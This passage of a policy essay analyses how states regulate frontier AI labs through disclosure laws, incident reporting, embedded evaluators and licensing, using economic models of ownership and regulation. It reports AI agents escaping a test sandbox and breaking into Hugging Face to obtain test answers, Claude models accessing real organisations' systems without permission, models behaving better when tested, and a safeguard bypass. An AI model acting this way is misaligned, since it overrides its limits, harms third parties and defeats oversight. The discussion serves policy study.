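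A company may also change the plan without anyone's consent, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This allows a lab to lower its standards lawfully under commercial pressure, or to raise them right after an accident without waiting for a legislature. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI began to rewrite its own safety rules after its models broke into Hugging Face in July.

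The RAISE Act copies most of this wording but tightens some of it. In the version published by the New York State Senate, a plan must describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten subjects. Both states require regular summaries of the risks from models that a lab uses internally. California lets a company choose its own reasonable schedule for these summaries, whereas in New York the responsible office must agree to the schedule. New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. This registers the developer but gives the office no power to judge whether the model is safe enough to release. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the codified law, includes a section on rulemaking. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*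 (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November and that the attorney general had set up a unit to enforce the law.

The European duties are broader on paper. Article 55 obliges a provider to evaluate its models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties as goals and leaves the detail to the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to write and follow a safety framework and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code is therefore more specific than the American laws about which risks to examine, but, much like them, it lets each company define the level at which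 a risk becomes unacceptable.

The American fines are small compared with the harms in question. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* puts the Californian maximum at $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage that SB 53 sets as a threshold for catastrophic risk. If the fine were the only reason to obey, *k* in the illustration above would be close to zero. But the fines are for broken promises and missing paperwork, and a lab caught breaking its published plan may lose more in customers and political goodwill than it pays to the state. It is uncertain whether a lab would be caught, and ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance.

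### An incident that the definitions missed

The Hugging Face breach shows how a rule can fail in its first serious case. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what happened. OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models could hack. Its researchers had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests and confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had told them to. OpenAI disclosed its part five days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

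California, New York and Illinois all oblige developers to report a "critical safety incident", and all three define it in the same way. The definition has four branches:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

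Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception branch could apply. Arnold and Llerena think it arguable that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to provoke what they did. They find it hardest to show that the breach demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state took a similar view, judging that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

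The law makes the first report depend on whether an agent meant to deceive and what its behaviour implies about future risk, but these questions can be answered only after an investigation. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of anything unexpected that reveals dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, including in models that a lab has not released. Because filing a report takes little effort, the law can require many that turn out not to matter.

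OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that the company wants developers to watch for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This description fits the Hugging Face breach very well but might not fit the next incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* concerns agents that took over a wiki. Since a wiki's contents are usually public, such agents could do a good deal of harm without touching anything confidential. A legislature that amends a definition after each accident will keep leaving new kinds of accident uncovered.

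The European rule did better, though perhaps by luck. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers the breach reportable under the Act but says future incidents may not be. The Next Web points to one possible gap, because the duties in Article 55 begin when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models involved as unreleased, which may be why the duty applied this time.

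States can fill such gaps without owning the developers. The legislature can widen the law. California's proposed Assure Act would cover more companies, and would apply to the development of models as well as their release, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). The legislature can also let an agency revise the details. SB 53 does this only to a small extent, since a state department must review the definition of a frontier model every year but can only recommend changes. Agency rulemaking is quicker than legislation and gives the regulator some of the residual rights that an owner would have, within limits that a court can enforce.

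Older and more general powers also help. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation after the breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena, which became public at the start of October. The state could therefore demand answers that its AI law had not required, though more than two months after the breach. A minister in charge of a state-owned lab could have asked the same questions on the first day. Ownership therefore has a real advantage in speed, but a better reporting rule would remove most of it.

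### Where in the supply chain a rule should fall

Many dangers appear only when another company adapts a lab's model to a particular use, such as screening patients. Legislators can impose a safety standard on the lab, the adapting company, or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this choice and find that a weak standard imposed only on the adapting company can make the final product less safe.

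In the simplest version of their model, the lab first brings the technology to a safety level *g*, and the adapter then raises it to *d*. Revenue grows with the final level of safety, and the two share it. Suppose revenue is 4*d*, each takes half, the lab's cost is *g*² and the adapter's is (*d* − *g*)². (These numbers are invented, and the equal shares are fixed for simplicity, whereas Laufer and colleagues mostly let the two bargain over them.)

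| | Lab's level *g* | Final level *d* | Lab's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapter must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Lab must reach 1.1, adapter 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Without a rule, the lab and the adapter each add one unit of safety, for a total of 2. If the law requires the adapter to bring the final product to 1.6, the lab can spend nothing on safety, because the adapter will have to do the work. The lab's profit rises, the adapter's falls sharply, and the product is less safe than it was before the law. A standard above 2 would not reduce safety, because it would exceed what the market delivers without a rule. Standards on both companies work best. Each company's spending raises the other's revenue, so both earn more when the law makes them each spend a little more than they would have chosen to.

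Laufer and colleagues find that the backfiring effect holds across many settings, provided that without regulation the lab would invest something in safety and the adapter would make a profit. The first condition may not hold for some dangers from frontier AI. If customers do not pay for protection against a danger, the lab may already be spending nothing on it, and a rule on adapters cannot reduce that spending further. The model also assumes that regulators measure safety perfectly and that everyone complies.

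A later model, in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), does not reproduce the effect. In it, one lab sells access to several firms competing for the same customers. Accidents cost those firms money, and safety training makes accidents rarer at a rate taken from research on how models improve with more data. Competition pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The lab may spend too little, because it cannot charge for all the value its safety work creates. A minimum standard for either the lab or the firms raises investment in safety, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the lab out of the market. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. A weak downstream rule may therefore backfire, but legislators need not assume it will.

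In both models, leaving the lab without a rule is more worrying than leaving the company that adapts its AI model without one. Neither model covers catastrophe in much depth, and Tsoy explicitly excludes it. Both tie the reward for safety to companies' market earnings, so harm to others counts only if it costs the companies money. They also assume that an AI model causes harm after another company has adapted it. At Hugging Face, the harm came from the lab's own testing, before there was any adapter to regulate.

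## What a regulator cannot see and an owner can

A rule works only if officials can find out what goes on inside a lab, and they may not know three things. The first is what safety costs the lab, so they cannot tell whether a precaution is unaffordable when the company says it is. The second is how hard the lab is trying to make its models safe and to find cheaper ways of doing so. The third is how dangerous a model is. The lab's managers know their own costs and effort, but they may know little more than the regulator about the danger.

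A state that buys a lab can learn at most what the lab's managers already know. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and got into the live systems of real organisations without permission. If the state had owned Anthropic before that search, the minister would presumably not have known about these cases either. But such ignorance depends partly on effort, since anyone at the company with access to the transcripts could have searched them earlier.

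### Paying a lab to be honest about its costs

In 1982 the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out how a regulator should treat a monopolist whose costs it does not know. Schmidt builds their solution into a model of privatization. Their solution also fits the earlier example, in which the state values a safety level *y* at 10*y* − *y*²/2 and each unit costs the lab either 2 or 4, with equal chance. Here the lab already knows its costs, unlike the firms in the auction, which bid before learning theirs and so had no private information to exploit.

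Suppose the regulator asked the lab for its unit cost, ordered the best safety level for that cost and reimbursed the lab at the cost it claimed. A lab with a unit cost of 2 would claim 4. It would then have to supply only 6 units, for which it would receive 24 and spend 12, making a profit of 12. To get an honest answer, the regulator must let the lab earn at least as much by telling the truth as by lying. Economists call this profit an information rent. It comes to 2 for every unit of safety the regulator would order from a high-cost lab.

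The regulator can therefore reduce the rent by ordering less from a high-cost lab. Each unit it cuts saves 2 if the lab's cost is low and loses about 10 − *y* − 4 = 6 − *y* if the cost is high. The two cases are equally likely, so it keeps cutting until 6 − *y* equals 2, at 4 units. It then offers the lab a choice of two contracts, 8 units for a payment of 24 or 4 units for 16. A low-cost lab earns 8 either way, so it has no reason to refuse the larger contract. A high-cost lab breaks even on the smaller one and would lose 8 on the larger.

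| | Regulator knows the cost | Regulator pays for honesty and keeps the level at 6 | Baron and Myerson's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety level if the unit cost is 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Safety level if the unit cost is 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Rent of a low-cost lab | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Average total surplus | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Average share of the state | 25 | 19 | 20 |

The state loses 5 by not knowing the lab's cost. On average, 4 of that goes to the lab as profit, and the remaining 1 is a loss to society as a whole. The state should therefore pay at most 5 to learn the cost, whether by sending in auditors or by buying the company. These figures treat every dollar left with the lab as lost. A regulator that cared as much about shareholders' profits as about public money would let the lab keep the profit and hold the level at 6.

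A regulator that sets rules but pays labs nothing has the same problem. A lab that could afford a strict standard says it cannot, and it collects its rent as leniency instead of money.

### Why a state might prefer not to know

Schmidt argued in 1990 that ownership brings inside information, and Carl Shapiro and Robert Willig took the same view in a separate paper that year. If they are right, an owner escapes this problem. Schmidt's example is British Telecom. The British government presumably found it harder to get detailed information about the company once it was private. A lab's owner would also have room to shape the accounts, because some experiments serve both safety and capability, and somebody has to decide which budget pays for the computing.

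If the state owned the lab in the example and could see its costs, it would order 8 or 6 units accordingly, pay no rent and keep the full 25. But both papers conclude that a government may be better off not knowing the lab's costs.

Shapiro and Willig assume that the official who controls a public firm, or regulates a private one, may have aims that parliament does not share, and that inside information helps the official pursue them. Parliament may therefore leave the firm in private hands to restrain the official. With AI labs, the obvious worry is that an intelligence agency learns of a dangerous capability and wants to use it.

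Schmidt's reason applies even to a government that means well. Suppose the lab's manager can work at finding cheaper safety methods, which raises the chance that a unit will cost 2 rather than 4. Nobody outside the lab can observe that work, and no contract can tie the manager's pay to the outcome. A minister who owned the lab might threaten to shrink the safety programme from 6 units to 4 if costs turned out high. But at the high cost, 6 units would still be worth 18 after costs and 4 units only 16, so the minister would lose 2 by carrying out the threat. The manager, who is on a fixed salary and can predict that the state will fund the programme at either cost, stops looking for cheaper methods. Economists call the expectation that the state will cover high costs a soft budget constraint.

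A regulator who does not know the lab's costs will in fact order only 4 units from a high-cost lab, because the smaller order limits the rent a low-cost lab can earn. A private owner who runs the lab therefore earns 8 if costs are low and nothing if they are high, and so has a reason to reduce them.

If this effort produces the even chance of low costs in the example, and the chance under public ownership is only *q*, the state-owned lab yields 32*q* + 18(1 − *q*), or 18 + 14*q*. The state's return from the regulated lab depends on whether it once sold the company. If it did, it could recover the expected rent in the sale price, so it gets the whole 24, and ownership is worse if *q* is below 3/7, or about 43%. If it did not recover the rent, it gets 20, and ownership is worse only if *q* is below 1/7, or about 14%.

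The American labs never belonged to the state, so the lower threshold seems to apply, which favours nationalization. But if the state had to compensate shareholders for their expected rent of 4, the threshold would rise back to 3/7.

These thresholds are rough. They fix the private lab's chance of low costs at one half, whereas in Schmidt's model that chance depends on the size of the rent. The 3/7 figure also leaves out the cost of the private manager's effort, which Schmidt subtracts. Including that cost lowers the threshold, though not below 1/3, because no manager would put in more effort than the extra rent is worth. Assuming that a state cannot reward its managers at all is also harsh, since public bodies do promote people and pay bonuses.

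The comparison also looks different if only safety counts. The regulated lab supplies 6 units on average, halfway between 8 and 4. The state-owned lab supplies 6 + 2*q*, which is never less than 6, and it still supplies 6 in the bad case. So public ownership in this example wastes money without making the lab less safe, and a government whose main fear was catastrophe would find Schmidt's objection fairly weak. The objection would be stronger if the safety budget were fixed, because expensive methods would then buy less safety.

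### Whether owners really know more

Schmidt acknowledges that the main drawback of both models is that they assume the owner knows more without explaining why. Sappington and Stiglitz doubt that public and private firms differ much in how they are run day to day. Members of Congress do not manage a public enterprise themselves, just as small shareholders do not manage a company. Both rely on a commission or board, which relies on a chief executive, and so on down to the managers who know the local conditions. Information can fail to get past any of these layers because someone withholds it or nobody recognises what it means.

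OpenAI's incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long this can take. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a brief by a UN General Assembly scientific panel, OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May. They did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, one to three months later. By comparison, only five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the breach and OpenAI's. The panel published its brief on September 21, roughly four months after the engineers saw the traffic.

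An owner could have shortened only the part of this delay that came after somebody at OpenAI understood what had happened. The longer part, between the first sign and the audit, happened inside the company, and a minister would have been one more layer above it. California's legal deadline of 15 days has the same limitation, because a company cannot report what it has not recognised.

The state also needs people who can interpret what they see. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are testing. An evaluator who tests a model without the software that turns it into an agent may miss what that software adds, and repeating someone else's test may require the model's weights. A ministry that nationalized a lab would acquire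 many experts, but they would be the people whose reports it needed to check.

### Testing from outside

Governments have begun to build their own expertise. The United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute both test frontier models. The title of an article in the newsletter Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, describes such testing as broken.

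Even a well-staffed institute learns a limited amount about a model if it can only send questions and read the answers. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator with this kind of access can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market without losing any compliant ones. In their scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter and chooses a licence whose value depends on how its model does on a sample of tests. The regulator benefits from the provider's private knowledge by setting terms under which a provider that knows its model falls short expects to lose money and stays away.

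Singh and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition, such a scheme exists only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. Checklists often break this requirement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law requires a model to refuse 90% of dangerous requests about biology and 90% of those about hacking. One model refuses 100% of the biology requests and 84% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A company that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 92% of both kinds and pass, without improving either model. The regulator can close the loophole only by also turning away some providers that meet the standard.

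In its basic form, the scheme relies on providers knowing how their own models would perform, so it does nothing about dangers that the providers have missed too.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators can look for such dangers because they see training records, internal tests and unreleased models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but as EconoTimes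 notes, it also decides what falls into those categories.

These terms are much better than the earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

A larger METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows what an evaluator can learn from inside and how little of it the public may get to see. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and included some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the evaluators saw benchmark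 scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to those models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The study began before the October announcement, and its terms let the company redact anything that was not already public. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR could tell readers that a redaction mattered, but readers had to take its judgment on trust.

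METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written privately. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This does not show that Anthropic misled anyone, but an outsider who had read only the public version would have been more confident than the company was that the factor was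 below 2, when a difference of a few hundredths could decide which side of the threshold it was on.

The same study suggests that even a lab may not know how much AI is speeding up its work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but they disagreed about how much of the company's acceleration was due to AI. A state that bought Anthropic would have faced the same uncertainty.

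OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, soon after Anthropic made the same pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors later that month, including one that gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

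Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic, October terms | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much as the company's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
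| What the company can keep out of print | Material in set categories, as the company judges | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, although Transluce will report publicly which requests the company declined. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators must bring the company in before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and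 that an evaluator finds its blind spots by talking to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo could not determine whether the models can act against their users.

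So a voluntary programme gives outsiders as much access as the company is comfortable with, and the company can change its mind. A statute could fix the terms and avoid much of the problem with redactions. Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason to keep evidence from rivals, and so from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator bound to secrecy. Transluce will already give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a law could require that the same report go to a public authority. The state would then see much of what an owner sees, but with the danger Shapiro and Willig pointed to, that an agency might use the information for its own purposes. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to publish ideas by December 15 on what governments might do to help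 such evaluators, covering who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent.

Better information could also weaken a lab's incentives. In Schmidt's model, a regulator who saw everything would be in the same position as an owner. The regulator would pay exactly what safety cost, so the lab would have no reason to make safety cheaper. Embedded evaluators mostly avoid this problem because they focus more on how models behave and what they can do than on what precautions cost. They cannot stop a release, because that requires licensing power.

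### A public lab as a yardstick

A state can also learn about private labs by running one of its own beside them. In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed yardstick competition, in which a regulator pays each firm according to the costs of similar firms. A firm that cuts its costs keeps the saving, because its own costs do not affect what it is paid. This would avoid Schmidt's difficulty, since the regulator could learn about costs without taking away the reward for reducing them.

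In the example, suppose a public lab always had the same unit cost as the private one. The state would know what to order from the private lab, pay no rent and keep 25 instead of 20. Now suppose the two costs matched only three times in four. When the public lab's cost was low, the private lab's probably would be too, so a regulator trying to save money would do best to offer only 16 for 8 units, which a high-cost lab would refuse. The state's average share would rise from 20 to about 21.3, but total surplus would fall from 24 to about 22.7, and one time in eight the private lab would supply no safety. A regulator should therefore be wary of making a low offer based on a rough comparison.

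Comparisons between AI labs are rough. METR measured Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own index, but got 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. A public lab that worked mainly on defence might differ from the private ones even more. It might also set a slack standard if, as Schmidt would expect, its managers had stopped trying to save money.

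Sappington and Stiglitz note that a government can create state firms or subsidise new private ones, but warn that this costs money. They add that a government can benefit from producing something itself even where a private firm would do so more cheaply, because the threat of losing the work makes private firms bid more competitively. That threat would not be credible to frontier labs unless the public lab kept up with them, and a public lab that trained only smaller models might never encounter the dangers that matter.

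Some of what an owner would see can be learned without public ownership. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so one evaluator could look at four labs in the same month. A competitor's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts. Both depended on there being several labs, and a government that merged them into one would lose this source of information.

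The better argument for a public lab may be that it would give the state staff who have trained large models themselves and are therefore harder to fool about what a precaution costs. Even a lab some way behind the frontier could train such people, and the regulator could then send them to inspect private labs.

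## Licensing: requiring approval before training or release

Evaluators can report a dangerous model but cannot stop a lab from training or releasing it. A licensing requirement gives the state that power by transferring one control right, the right to approve a training run or release, from the lab's owners to a public authority.

Economists claim that the main advantage of ownership is that it makes it easier to deal with dangers that no rule foresaw. How well a licensing authority can do this depends on the statute. If it must approve every model that passes a fixed list of tests, the licence works like a rule, except that the lab has to wait for approval. An authority that may refuse any model it is not satisfied is safe can also act on dangers that nobody listed. This power gives it some indirect influence inside the lab, because it can withhold approval until the lab moves more engineers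 onto a safety problem.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that regulators start with broad principles under close oversight and move towards detailed rules as knowledge improves. They assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If they are right, this favours licences, because each approval is a judgement of this kind. The drawback is that developers are less certain what will be approved.

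### The steps of a licence

An applicant has some room to hide things or to influence the outcome at every step.

1. A threshold determines which models need approval. If it counts computing power, a lab can train just below it. If it measures ability, the lab can put off the test that would settle the matter.
2. The lab submits evidence. It chooses which tests to run, how hard to push the model, and which results to include.
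3. The authority tests the model itself or sends someone it trusts. The lab may supply a version that differs from the one it will sell, and some models behave better when they can tell that they are being tested.
4. The authority decides. The lab can point to waiting customers and foreign rivals, and officials who need its experts to explain the evidence will hear its interpretation first.
5. The authority attaches conditions, such as a list of permitted customers or a filter on certain requests. The lab knows what each condition would cost, so it can steer officials towards the cheap ones.
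6. The authority monitors use after release. The lab holds the records, and can show an inspector only what it has kept.
7. The authority withdraws the licence if new dangers appear. Withdrawal hurts more people as more customers come to depend on the model, so a lab gains protection by spreading it quickly. If the lab has published the weights, nobody can recall them.

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows why the last two steps matter. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered restrictions because other researchers had found a bypass.

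### Approval before training or before release

Approval before release comes too late to prevent harm that starts inside the lab. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a release licence would not have applied. Such a licence would also do nothing about the theft of an unreleased model's weights, a lab using such a model to speed up its own research, or a model escaping its developers' control during training.

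Approval before training could prevent all of these, but the authority has to decide before the model exists. It can examine the lab's security, the size of the planned run, the previous model's abilities and the plan for testing the new one during training. It is therefore judging the developer more than the model, and it will make more mistakes of both kinds. A compromise is to require further approval at set points during training, and again before the lab uses the model for its own research. This would catch some surprises early, but it would interrupt the run.

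A training licence also takes more from the owners, because it reaches into internal control, whereas a release licence concerns only external control.

### Mistakes, and who pays for the evidence

Two models of drug approval help explain how a licensing authority can make mistakes. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) study a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can run experiments that the regulator observes, and it decides whether to submit the product. The regulator reviews only the products that firms submit, and may approve bad ones or refuse good ones. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model one party paying for research to persuade another to grant approval, and compare arrangements that give the two sides different powers.

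An example with invented numbers shows how these choices interact. Suppose releasing a safe model is worth $1 billion to the public and releasing a dangerous one costs the public $9 billion. If *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, the expected benefit of approval exceeds the expected harm when 1 − *p* > 9*p*, so the authority should approve only if *p* is below 10%. If one model in five is dangerous, an authority with no evidence about individual models should refuse them all.

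A test passes 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. After one pass, *p* is 0.06/0.78, or about 7.7%, which is low enough. Each test costs the lab $100 million, and the lab earns $400 million from an approved model whether or not it does harm. Testing ends at the first failure. The table assumes that the lab applies and knows no more than the authority about whether its model is safe.

| Passes required | Safe models refused, per 1,000 models | Dangerous models approved, per 1,000 models | Average gain to the public | Average profit of the lab after testing |
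|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 60 | $180 million | $212 million |
| Two | 152 | 18 | $486 million | $88 million |
| Three | 217 | 5 | $535 million | −$9 million |

The public would gain most if the authority required three passes, but the lab would then expect a loss and would not apply, so the authority does better to require two. But it will be tempted to break that promise. Once a model has passed twice, a third test at the lab's expense raises the public's expected gain from $730 million to $803 million. The lab has already paid for the first two tests, so it would pay for the third as well. A lab that expected this would never apply. The discretion that lets an authority deal with unforeseen dangers also lets it keep asking for more tests, so a good statute has to limit these extra demands while still letting the authority respond to unforeseen dangers.

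If the state paid for the tests, it would want to require only two passes, which yield $308 million after testing costs, compared with $290 million for three. But charging the lab helps when the lab knows more than the authority. A lab that knew its model was dangerous would have a 9% chance of passing twice, worth $36 million, and would expect to spend $130 million on tests, so it would not apply. This deterrent disappears when approval is valuable enough. The same lab would apply if an approved model earned $4 billion, which is probably closer to a frontier developer's position.

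Selective reporting can make this calculation wrong. If a lab ran the test privately up to three times and reported only a pass, *p* would still be about 14% after that pass, and the authority should refuse approval. The authority therefore has to run the tests itself or make labs register each test before running it.

The authority is stricter when the possible disaster is larger. If a dangerous model would cost $999 billion, the threshold falls to 0.1% and a model must pass the test six times. 47% of safe models would fail to do so. Six passes are this informative only if they are independent, and repeated runs of one test would miss the same dangers. Henry and Ottaviani find that giving the party that does the research more authority can be better for society when evidence is expensive enough. That argument presumably weakens as the harm to outsiders grows, because evidence is then worth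 more.

### What Washington did in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after the White House pulled back an earlier version in late May, according to The Cairo Review. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the NSA director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A model dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen would not count.

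The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and the government could choose those partners together. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

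The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often.

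On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

If Anthropic's tests were sound, the government withdrew a model that added little to what attackers could already do, and the public could not use it for 18 days. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence. The government also lacked a suitable legal power. It used an export control, which excluded people by nationality, whereas a licensing authority could have ordered a better filter and left the model in use.

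Two White House offices next asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on June 26 by releasing a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

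OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to such a process becoming the norm, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI had agreed to the process because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. The administration cleared that release on July 8.

The White House announced in early August that the voluntary framework was complete. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the document by mid-October.

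### Whether this amounts to licensing

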